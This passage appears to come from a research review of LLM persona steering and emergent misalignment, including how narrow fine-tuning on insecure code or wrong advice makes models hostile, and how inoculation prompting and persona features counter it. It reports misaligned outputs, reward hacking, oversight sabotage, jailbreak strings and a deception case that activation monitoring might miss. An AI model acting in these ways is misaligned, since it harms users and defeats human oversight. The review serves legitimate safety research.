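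The formula becomes inaccurate under strong steering. For the moral nihilist personas, it held only up to a strength of about 1.5 in either direction. With much stronger steering, the answers approached an even split between "Yes" and "No", however many examples the context contained. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in phi-4-mini it had no clear effect. This could mean that phi-4-mini represents the personas differently, or that the researchers' method failed to find the right vector.

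Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief and examples as evidence. The formula can't confirm this interpretation, because a constant added to the log odds has the same effect whether we call it prior or evidence. The experiment does support the claim that the effects of steering and examples are close to additive within a limited range.

### Steering three attention heads

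Strong steering can also make a model's text incoherent. Izawa and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the vector is usually added to the residual stream. The stream combines the output of all earlier layers, so a vector computed from it may contain much that is unrelated to the trait.

Researchers looked for where a trait first appears inside the model. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which work separately and add their results together. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads in one layer contributed most to all six traits tested, including humour, sycophancy and evil. When they gave Qwen a system prompt for a trait and switched off these heads, the trait weakened sharply but the text stayed coherent.

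Steering only these heads gave the best balance between trait expression and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The researchers had a language model score both qualities from 0 to 100, then averaged the trait scores each method could reach with coherence of at least 80. When they steered Qwen to be more humorous, this average was 60.7 for the three heads and 17.8 for the usual point in the residual stream.

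The exceptions in Llama all involved strengthening a harmful trait. For example, when the goal was to make Llama invent more facts, steering the residual stream just after the attention layer scored 56.3, while steering the three heads scored 38.5. In two larger models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, the important heads were spread over several layers, so steering three heads may not be enough to control those models.

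The study also found that standard benchmarks can miss the damage from steering. For every trait except hallucination, scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Instruction-following scores declined too late to serve as a warning. *The Assistant Axis* relied partly on these two kinds of test to show that capping does no harm. Capping is a milder intervention and the published examples read well, but measuring coherence directly would make the claim more convincing.

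### Answers that don't fit any character

If a character's traits explain an assistant's answers, the answers should resemble those of a person or at least a plausible fictional character, but some don't. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its answer with "No", then corrected itself in the next sentence and apologised.

Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. They think the network was trying to portray an Assistant that both knows arithmetic and says "No" to such questions, and failed to combine the two. A simpler explanation is that training raised the logit of "No" at the start of such answers, and the network then continued from a bad first token. Neither explanation has been tested on this example.

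Another difficulty is that researchers can use gradients to find strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with harmful requests. The network is unlikely to associate these strings with an obliging character. Marks and colleagues compare the strings' effect to intoxication, in which the character remains but the network portrays it badly.

This defence is reasonable, since a network can only portray a character as well as its abilities allow. But if human-like answers support the theory and strange ones count as failed portrayals, hardly any single answer can refute it. Predicting which failures will occur would be a stronger test.

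### Representations that are new after post-training

The theory is easier to test inside the network, where it predicts that post-training mostly reuses representations learned in pretraining. Researchers check this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the post-trained version too, which suggests that most features keep their meaning.

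Some features are specific to the post-trained model, though Marks and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which these were fewer than 1% of the total. They can still be important, and they often concern behaviour that developers deliberately train, such as refusing requests or responding to false information. It isn't known whether these features extend the Assistant's character or do something unrelated to any character.

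Researchers using these tools may also overestimate how much the network reuses features from pretraining. If those features are easier to interpret than ones learned later, studies would mostly find the reused ones. Marks and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and compare it to searching only under a streetlight.

Much of the evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic co-wrote *Persona Vectors*, *The Assistant Axis* and the account of the persona selection model. Bigelow and colleagues and Izawa and colleagues worked independently of this circle, but they steered only post-trained models. Their results therefore support the idea that traits correspond to directions in the activations, but provide little evidence about whether those directions come from pretraining.

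The persona selection model predicts that networks learn to represent emotions during pretraining, so base models should have these representations too. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) reports a small independent test of this prediction. Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two beside a photograph and an urn, and compared them with 96 neutral scenes. In both the base and post-trained versions of three models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, a simple classifier perfectly separated the emotional scenes from the neutral ones using the model's activations.

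The prediction was correct, but it would also follow from many other theories. A network needs to recognise grief to predict stories, whether or not an assistant based on a character is later built from it. The experiment also measured how models process other people's emotions, not how they represent the Assistant's.

### Whether the persona explains all goal-directed behaviour

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network might have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues leave this question open and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the "shoggoth" view holds that the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the operating-system view holds that the network only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.

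Two main arguments support the operating-system view. The first is that post-training may add little to what a base model can do, although researchers disagree about this, as they do about RL's effect on reasoning. The second is that reusing a character is an easy way to fit the training data. A network that can already simulate people with all kinds of goals would gain little from developing a separate way of pursuing goals, especially when its training consists mostly of conversations.

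Networks can also learn to pursue goals without any characters to imitate. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of chess and Go from randomly initialised networks that never saw a human game. Longer post-training, or training on tasks far from human conversation, such as running factories, could similarly teach a language model to pursue goals without imitating a character. Marks and colleagues say that their theory didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure this.

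One of their experiments rules out the simplest version of the operating-system view. They wrote a user's message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a probability problem if a coin landed on heads and a request to poison a city's water supply if it landed on tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

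Text prediction alone would not explain a bias towards heads, so post-training had also changed how the model predicts text outside the Assistant's turns. The network may have acquired its own preferences, as the shoggoth view holds, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the rest of the text, as a looser operating-system view holds. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

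Marks and colleagues also describe a middle view, in which the network learns a simple rule for switching between characters. Suppose it can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Either way it would deceive users, but in the second case neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know about the event. A developer who monitored the activations for a dishonest character might then find nothing wrong.

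## When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model began to give hostile and harmful answers to questions that didn't involve code. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model.

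### From insecure code to hostile answers

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply that contained a vulnerability. Betley and colleagues also published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. On a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. One such answer, to a request for philosophical thoughts, was that humans should be subservient to AI. The 20% figure applies only to that set of questions and isn't an estimate for ordinary conversations. According to Nature Asia's English summary, the effect appeared in several models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

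Any fine-tuning on code might conceivably weaken a model's earlier training. To rule this out, researchers use control datasets that closely resemble the harmful ones but contain no misbehaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect with insecure code and with examples of reward hacking, but the control datasets for both did not cause it.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers did not. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model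 suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. All the advice datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code, though Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they generated the data. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. This criterion is stricter than the one in the original test, so the rates aren't comparable.

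A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree after the same training, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

Even harmless data can make a model misaligned. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

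### Characters that fit the training data

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious character.

The same reasoning covers changes unrelated to harm. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. A writer who uses such names probably lived in the 19th century, and such a writer would also say there are 38 states.

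Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for pretraining text, which gave about 2.1 million features. They then measured how much each feature's activation on the test questions rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They steered the model with each of these and found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

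The strongest of the ten features activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this "toxic persona" feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features activate on sarcasm. This fits the theory, because a person who gives terrible advice may be joking rather than malicious.

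The features also help explain why different datasets produce different behaviour. Obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and models trained on it gave more absurd answers. Steering towards the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors. These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because the one linking sarcasm to absurd answers used only one training run per dataset.

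Wang and colleagues selected the ten features for their ability to cause misalignment, so it isn't surprising that they can. Better evidence is that the same features had this effect in models trained on different data. The change in the toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model in the paper's main comparison from every aligned one.

Training on bad advice also weakens the model's existing character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the features whose activation fell most after this training. The feature with the largest drop is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering the misaligned models back towards it reduced both misalignment and incoherent answers to below 1% in all of them. But steering the original model away from many of the best features of this kind made it misaligned only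 to a limited extent. Losing the helpful character therefore seems to leave the model less protected against misalignment without making it malicious.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same change. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons step by step before answering, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned in several fields, even though a score contains much less information than an example response. They suggest that training can easily produce the misaligned character because the network already represents it. References to a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in o3-mini's written reasoning.

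After reinforcement learning, the version of o3-mini without safety training was more misaligned than the ordinary one, but this difference didn't appear with supervised fine-tuning. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses a model already writes, and a model without safety training probably writes more harmful ones to begin with.

### Evidence for other mechanisms

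*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that training on insecure code may not only switch a model to a villainous character but also damage its ability to portray distinct characters. The paper compares models trained on insecure code with the original models playing toxic characters. Without any persona in the prompt, the insecure-code models gave ratings that clustered near the top of the scale, whereas the original models' ratings in toxic roles were more varied. If fine-tuning only switched the model to a villain it could already play, we would expect the two sets of ratings to look alike.

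Overlaps between prompts, which carry the effects of fine-tuning from one prompt to another, may also matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could partly predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in similar directions. This is compatible with the persona account, since prompts could overlap because they bring out the Assistant's character.

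### Early signs and repair

Real training data is more likely to be partly bad than entirely bad. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in datasets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which the test questions didn't yet reveal any misalignment, so a developer could use the feature as an early warning.

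The feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. That model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight but scored 0% on the 44 questions, so a test for one kind of misalignment can miss others.

A little more fine-tuning can reverse most emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 steps of four examples each. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour remained after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Unrelated good examples can therefore remove most of the broad change while leaving more of the narrow habit than secure code does.

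### Questionnaires and number sequences

Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can change a model's answers on other tests. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models on psychologists' questionnaires for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Each example paired one statement with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever scored higher for the trait, and the Machiavellianism dataset had only 36 statements.

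The table shows the average results for the original models and the models trained on those 36 statements.

| Test | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism on a different questionnaire (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 |
| Harmful actions approved when both rules and consequences count against them | 22.3% | 54.0% |
| Harmful actions approved when they would bring a greater benefit | 49.6% | 71.2% |
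| Selfish lies told in three opportunities | 1.03 | 1.43 |

The new questionnaire shared no statements with the training data, so the models hadn't simply memorised their answers. Training on the opposite answers lowered the scores for all three traits, so the change wasn't just general damage from fine-tuning.

However, the traits weren't very distinct. Models trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic scored higher for Machiavellianism than for the trait they had learned. The questions in the moral tests were only about whether to take an action, so a general tendency to say yes could account for part of the increase. All the tests used ratings or two-way choices, which resemble a questionnaire more than hostile free-form answers resemble insecure code. Studies of prompted personas have also found that a model's answers to questionnaires can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

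In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model with some trait writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquires the trait. The numbers don't appear to show the trait, so a developer who read every training example would find nothing to remove.

The persona account doesn't easily explain this result, because it's hard to see why a particular list of numbers would suggest one character over another. An explanation based on overlaps in the weights seems more natural. When the second model learns to match the first one's numbers, its weights may move towards the first model's, which would also change its other answers.

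### Inoculation prompting

If emergent misalignment depends on what the training examples imply about the Assistant, changing the training prompts should change the result even when the responses stay the same. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. Developers fine-tune the model with an instruction in each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

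In the earlier example, one flippant reply raised the joker's probability from 1% to about 34%, and one insecure reply could do the same for a malicious character. But if the prompt asks for insecure code, the malicious character might comply 95% of the time and the good one 90%. The same reply would then raise the probability of malice only from 1% to about 1.06%, because an obedient assistant would also write it.

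Tan and colleagues first tested the method by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half, the trained model reliably answered in French.

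They then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment (insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes). The prompt greatly reduced the misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The prompt accounts for the malice but doesn't specify which vulnerability to write or which music to prefer, so the model still has to learn these from the examples.

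The prompt's effect depends on its meaning. A prompt that described a habit of writing subtly faulty code also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention faults had no such effect. In another experiment, insecure code appeared only when the user's message contained a special trigger. The researchers didn't have to name the trigger to protect the model. They could write in the prompt that the assistant was evil only when the message contained an unusual token.

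Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the training response less surprising, so fine-tuning changes the weights less. The same reasoning applies to adding a persona vector during fine-tuning.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also prevent more of it afterwards. The table shows the correlations.

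| Model and task | Unwanted behaviour in the training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, scoring restaurant reviews | Giving higher scores whenever a review mentions ambience | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2 7B base, replying to Reddit posts | Insulting the other person | 0.69 |
| Mixtral, writing code | Passing only the test shown in the prompt | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B, finding common divisors | Telling users that they are right | 0.57 |

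A developer can therefore compare candidate instructions without a training run for each one. But this comparison failed when Wichers and colleagues trained the Qwen base model to write code. None of the instructions made the model cheat before training, although they did reduce cheating after it. When the training data consisted entirely of cheating solutions, two of the four instructions still led to better results than the original model's. The instructions can't have worked by making those solutions likely from the start. Since the base model had not yet learned to follow instructions, it may have learned to connect the instruction with cheating during training.

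Small changes in wording can make the method much less effective. In the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The developer also needs to know which behaviour to name. Adding the instructions to data without any bad behaviour caused no significant loss on the main tasks, but it made the model trained on Reddit replies worse at following instructions.

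Inoculation also doesn't remove the behaviour completely. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in models inoculated against it. They can't fully explain this, since the prompt had not appeared in training and doesn't ask for malice. A model could therefore pass a safety test with an ordinary prompt and still misbehave when a user's prompt resembles the training data.

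### Predicting how far a persona spreads

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found that the rate of a behaviour on the trained topic often predicts its rate on another topic. The study used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. The researchers trained them to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to agree uncritically with users about law or medicine. They then measured the same behaviour on other topics, such as cooking and DIY repairs.

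The relationship is

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

Φ⁻¹, the probit function, turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1.64 for 95% and about −2.05 for 2%. The intercept, α, sets the line's height, and the slope, β, sets how quickly the behaviour increases on the other topic as the model learns it on the trained topic.

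Each pair of topics has its own line. When training could change every layer, all five models fell close to the same line for most pairs. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to DIY, the line explained 97% of the variation. However, the researchers varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so the models learned anywhere from almost nothing to a great deal. Even a loose relationship can produce a high figure over such a wide range.

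A harder test is to fit the line on four models and use it to predict the fifth. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always guessing the new model's own average. The median score was 0.94 for uncritical agreement but 0.67 for unsafe advice, and 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below zero. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours, which is accurate enough to warn a developer of a large problem but not to show that a rare behaviour will stay rare.

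The researchers looked for training settings that would teach the behaviour on one topic without spreading it to others. LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, didn't do this. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for LoRA ranks from 1 to 256 stayed within 0.13 of those for full fine-tuning. Changing the weight decay, which penalises large weights, also changed the slope for any topic by at most 0.13. These settings could reduce the spread, but mainly by making the model learn less on the trained topic too. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules and didn't find one that gave clearly better alignment at a similar training error.

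In these results, "unsafe" covers dangerous advice as well as open malice. On a large sample of medical and DIY answers, the study's automatic judge marked 25.4% as unsafe, while the stricter test from Betley and colleagues marked only 4.3% as misaligned, so most of the unsafe answers were dangerous advice. The relationship was still nearly linear under the stricter test, but the results mainly show bad advice spreading to other kinds of advice, which is a smaller change than from code to hostility.

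### Training only some of the layers

The slope depended on which layers the researchers trained. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to DIY, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models.

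The effect on actual rates also depends on the intercepts. Suppose a model starts with 2% unsafe answers on both topics. The intercepts are then about −0.76 for the first three layers and −1.29 for the last three. If training raises the medical rate to 95%, the first three layers give −0.76 + 0.63 × 1.64, or about 0.28, which corresponds to a DIY rate of 61%. The table lists the results for other medical rates.

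| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe DIY answers, first three layers trained | Unsafe DIY answers, last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 22% | 10% |
| 95% | 61% | 25% |

The researchers also compared training runs directly, without fitted lines, by pairing runs whose rates on the trained topic differed by at most two percentage points. Across 1,450 comparisons on other topics, training the last layers gave a lower rate 63% of the time, with a median difference of about 2 points. But among the 376 comparisons where both models had learned the behaviour well, with rates of at least 50%, it gave a lower rate 94% of the time, and the median difference was 28 points.

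Uncritical agreement spread as easily from the last layers as from the first, and in both cases the rate on other topics was close to the rate on the trained one. In the training examples, a user typically gives their name, states a mistaken belief and gets agreement. The behaviour may spread because this form stays the same when the topic changes from law to finance, so the model treats all the topics as one task.

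Training only the later layers can also limit how far the skills a developer wants will spread. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, its improvements carried over less to other kinds of text and other languages if they changed only the later layers.

No one knows why the position of the layers matters. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend from early to late layers. This doesn't fit the explanation that later layers have less influence on the unsafe persona in general, because steering should then show a similar pattern.

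## Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared on the same task

A developer who wants a more agreeable chatbot could write a prompt, add a steering vector or fine-tune the model. We need studies that apply several methods to the same target and score the results the same way to find out which works best.

### Making a model mention a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, gave every method the same job, which was to make a model work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers to unrelated requests. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two post-trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for responding to the request and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

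score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, so an excellent answer that never mentions the bridge scores the same as incoherent text about it. The table shows average scores for the main methods.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The context | 0.71 | 1.07 |
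| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained edit | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along one computed direction | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations, along one learned feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

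Prompting's clear lead comes entirely from results on the larger model. On the smaller one, it ties with LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues count as fine-tuning even though it edits the activations without changing the original weights. If we counted LoReFT as steering, the gap between steering and the other methods would look much smaller.

The difference in means is the same calculation that produces persona vectors. It was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, with a score of 0.94 where 1 is perfect, but it was poor at making the model write about a concept. A direction that identifies a concept well may therefore be a poor choice for steering the model.

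The comparison used the same concepts, kind of requests and judge for all the methods, and the researchers tuned each method's settings separately. The training data differed: fine-tuning used 72 example answers per concept, most steering methods used those plus another 72 without the concept, and the prompt used none, though another language model wrote it. For steering, the researchers also picked the best of 14 strengths on five requests and tested it on five others. They made no such adjustment for the prompts and fine-tuned models, so steering lost despite this advantage. Full fine-tuning ran on only 20 concepts, so its rank is uncertain.

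### Attempts to close the gap

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the autoencoder features had done badly because their labels were wrong. A feature labelled "baseball" can't pass the test if it stands for something else. They relabelled features in Gemma-2-9B using the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. With labels from several forums, the features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

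But the LoRA score was for AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too if it had been rerun with them. The researchers also kept at most 50 matches per forum, partly by selecting features that seemed likely to steer well. Unlike prompting, this method works only for concepts that have a suitable feature. The researchers present choosing a separate strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing one for each concept.

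Steering with the relabelled features scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept rating alone. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) argue that steering falls behind prompting because a prompt strongly affects the activations at some tokens and barely changes them at others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. They trained small models to imitate the effects of prompts by estimating how much to steer at each token. They report that this method outperforms existing steering methods and compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. The method learns from prompts that already work, so it wouldn't help a developer who can't find one.

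The comparison also depends on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares prompting with steering on personality, sentiment and features of language, at three levels of detail. A coarse target might be a cheerful tone, and a fine target might be a particular way of expressing it. Steering could match or beat prompting at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the other two, while prompting did about equally well at all three. A trained steering vector did better than vectors computed without training, and adding examples to the prompt improved prompting.

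### The same facts in the context or the weights

Developers can also use prompts or fine-tuning to give a model information rather than a behaviour. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models the same invented facts either in the context or as fine-tuning data, then asked about unstated implications of those facts.

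In a reversal test, a document could state that morbs are heavier than tivs, and the question would be whether tivs are lighter than morbs. In an inference test, one document could state that all morbs are drons and another that all drons are blue, and the question would be whether morbs are blue. Because the facts are invented, the model can't have learned the answers in pretraining.

Overall, the models handled several kinds of inference more flexibly when the facts were in the context than after fine-tuning. This fits Berglund and colleagues' example of the mayor, in which the fine-tuned model learned the fact in only one direction. A model with the sentence in its context can process all of it before answering.

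Fine-tuned models sometimes got reversals right when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. The researchers also improved fine-tuning by having a model reason about the facts in its context and adding that reasoning to the training data.

The two methods received the same information, but the fine-tuned model had the harder task because it had to recall the documents as well as use them. A model with the documents in its prompt only has to use them, but it must process them again for every question, which a fine-tuned model doesn't have to do.

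### Predicting what a particular person will answer

To simulate a survey respondent, a model must capture how that person differs from others. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares persona prompts with fine-tuning on this task, using predictions and models released by earlier studies.

Suppose the average answer to a question is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ann answers 70. A model that predicts 60 for everybody is only 10 points off, although it knows nothing about Ann. Ahn and colleagues therefore subtract the average human answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions. They then square the correlation between the two sets of deviations:

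R² = Corr(actual answer − question average, predicted answer − question average)²

In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Their answers changed enough that even an ideal predictor could reach only 61.2%.

In another dataset, with 133 questions and 1,728 people, GPT-4.1 scored 0.10% without a persona, 2.19% with each person's demographics and 4.44% with a full record of their earlier survey answers. Richer personas helped but left nearly everything unexplained. On an ordinary accuracy scale, GPT-4.1 scored 75.80 with the full record, while predicting that each person would give the average of other people's answers scored 76.91. A researcher can calculate that average only after other people have taken the survey, so it can't replace a model on new questions.

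Fine-tuning made individual predictions worse. The researchers measured how much of the variation in people's deviations a model could predict. They counted only people's particular reactions to each question, excluding any general tendency to answer high or low. GPT-4.1 predicted 4.31% with the full persona and 1.71% after fine-tuning on participants' earlier answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, on the first dataset, the figure fell from 5.67% to 0.52%.

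Yet the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 looked more human in one respect, as the spread of its answers to a typical question rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But its answers seldom matched those of the individual people it was simulating.

These comparisons are unusually direct because they used the same people, questions and underlying models. However, Ahn and colleagues used the fine-tuned models as other teams had released them, and one had received only light training on 500 people, so better training might improve the results. Results from a third model, Qwen2.5-14B, suggest that new questions would remain difficult. After supervised fine-tuning on 170 social science experiments, it scored 7.57% on those experiments and 0.73% on 40 others. An untuned GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77% on the same 40, but it is a different model, so it is not an exact control.

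The personas may also contain information that the language models don't use. A simple statistical model using the same survey records scored 9.00% in the larger comparison, about twice GPT-4.1's score. But it had also learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting.

### A claim to match fine-tuning with vector arithmetic

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) claim that steering can control personality about as well as fine-tuning, without any training. Their method, which uses the ten personality vectors described earlier, scored 9.60 on the PersonalityBench test, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning.

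Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*. It has about 90 questions per trait, such as whether to lend a friend money saved for a holiday. Each method has to make Llama-3-8B show first one end of a trait and then the other. A language model rates how strongly each answer expresses the intended end, from 1 to 5. The final score is the sum of the averages for the two ends, so the maximum is 10.

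| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 9.61 |
| PERSONA vectors | 9.60 |
| Detailed prompt | 9.43 |
| Changing selected neurons | 9.43 |
| Prompt with a single adjective | 8.39 |
| Older vector method (ActAdd) | 8.20 |

A detailed prompt is only 0.18 points behind fine-tuning, so the test does little to distinguish good methods. Feng and colleagues' vectors beat fine-tuning on neuroticism (9.79 against 9.42) and openness (9.81 against 9.66), although they call fine-tuning the upper bound. The fine-tuned model used a single LoRA setting, with a rank of 8, and a different setting might have scored higher.

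The paper describes a controlled comparison in which all training-free methods used the same base model, judge and settings. However, its main results for all the other methods match those of Deng and colleagues to the last digit, including the variances, which suggests that the team copied them instead of running the methods again. If so, even a small change in the judge between the two studies could shift the scores by more than 0.01.

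Another table in the paper, which separates the two ends of each trait, also appears to contain a mistake. It gives the single-adjective prompt 4.77 for nervous answers and 4.77 for calm ones, a total of 9.54. In the main table, the single-adjective prompt scores 7.18 for neuroticism, and the detailed prompt scores 9.54.

The method also depends on good prompts, because the vectors come from answers written under contrasting system prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts used for the 9.60 score. With prompts from Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 9.28, which is lower than Llama scored when simply given the detailed prompt.

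In AxBench, a vector computed in a similar way did very badly. One likely reason is that AxBench gives no credit to an answer that shows the concept but ignores the request, whereas the main PersonalityBench score counts only the trait. Personality is also a broader target than many AxBench concepts.

Results for the same trait can vary greatly between tests. On PersonalityBench, the vector for the antagonistic end of agreeableness scored 4.75 out of 5. Feng and colleagues call this end self-interest, and in their own trait test, strong steering towards it raised the score only from 7.7 to 20.8 out of 100. The two tests used different questions and judges.

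Feng and colleagues compared their automatic ratings with those of three human experts and found an average correlation of 0.91. But this check used a different judge and questionnaire from the comparison with fine-tuning, so it supports the finding that the vectors change personality but not the finding that they do so as well as fine-tuning.

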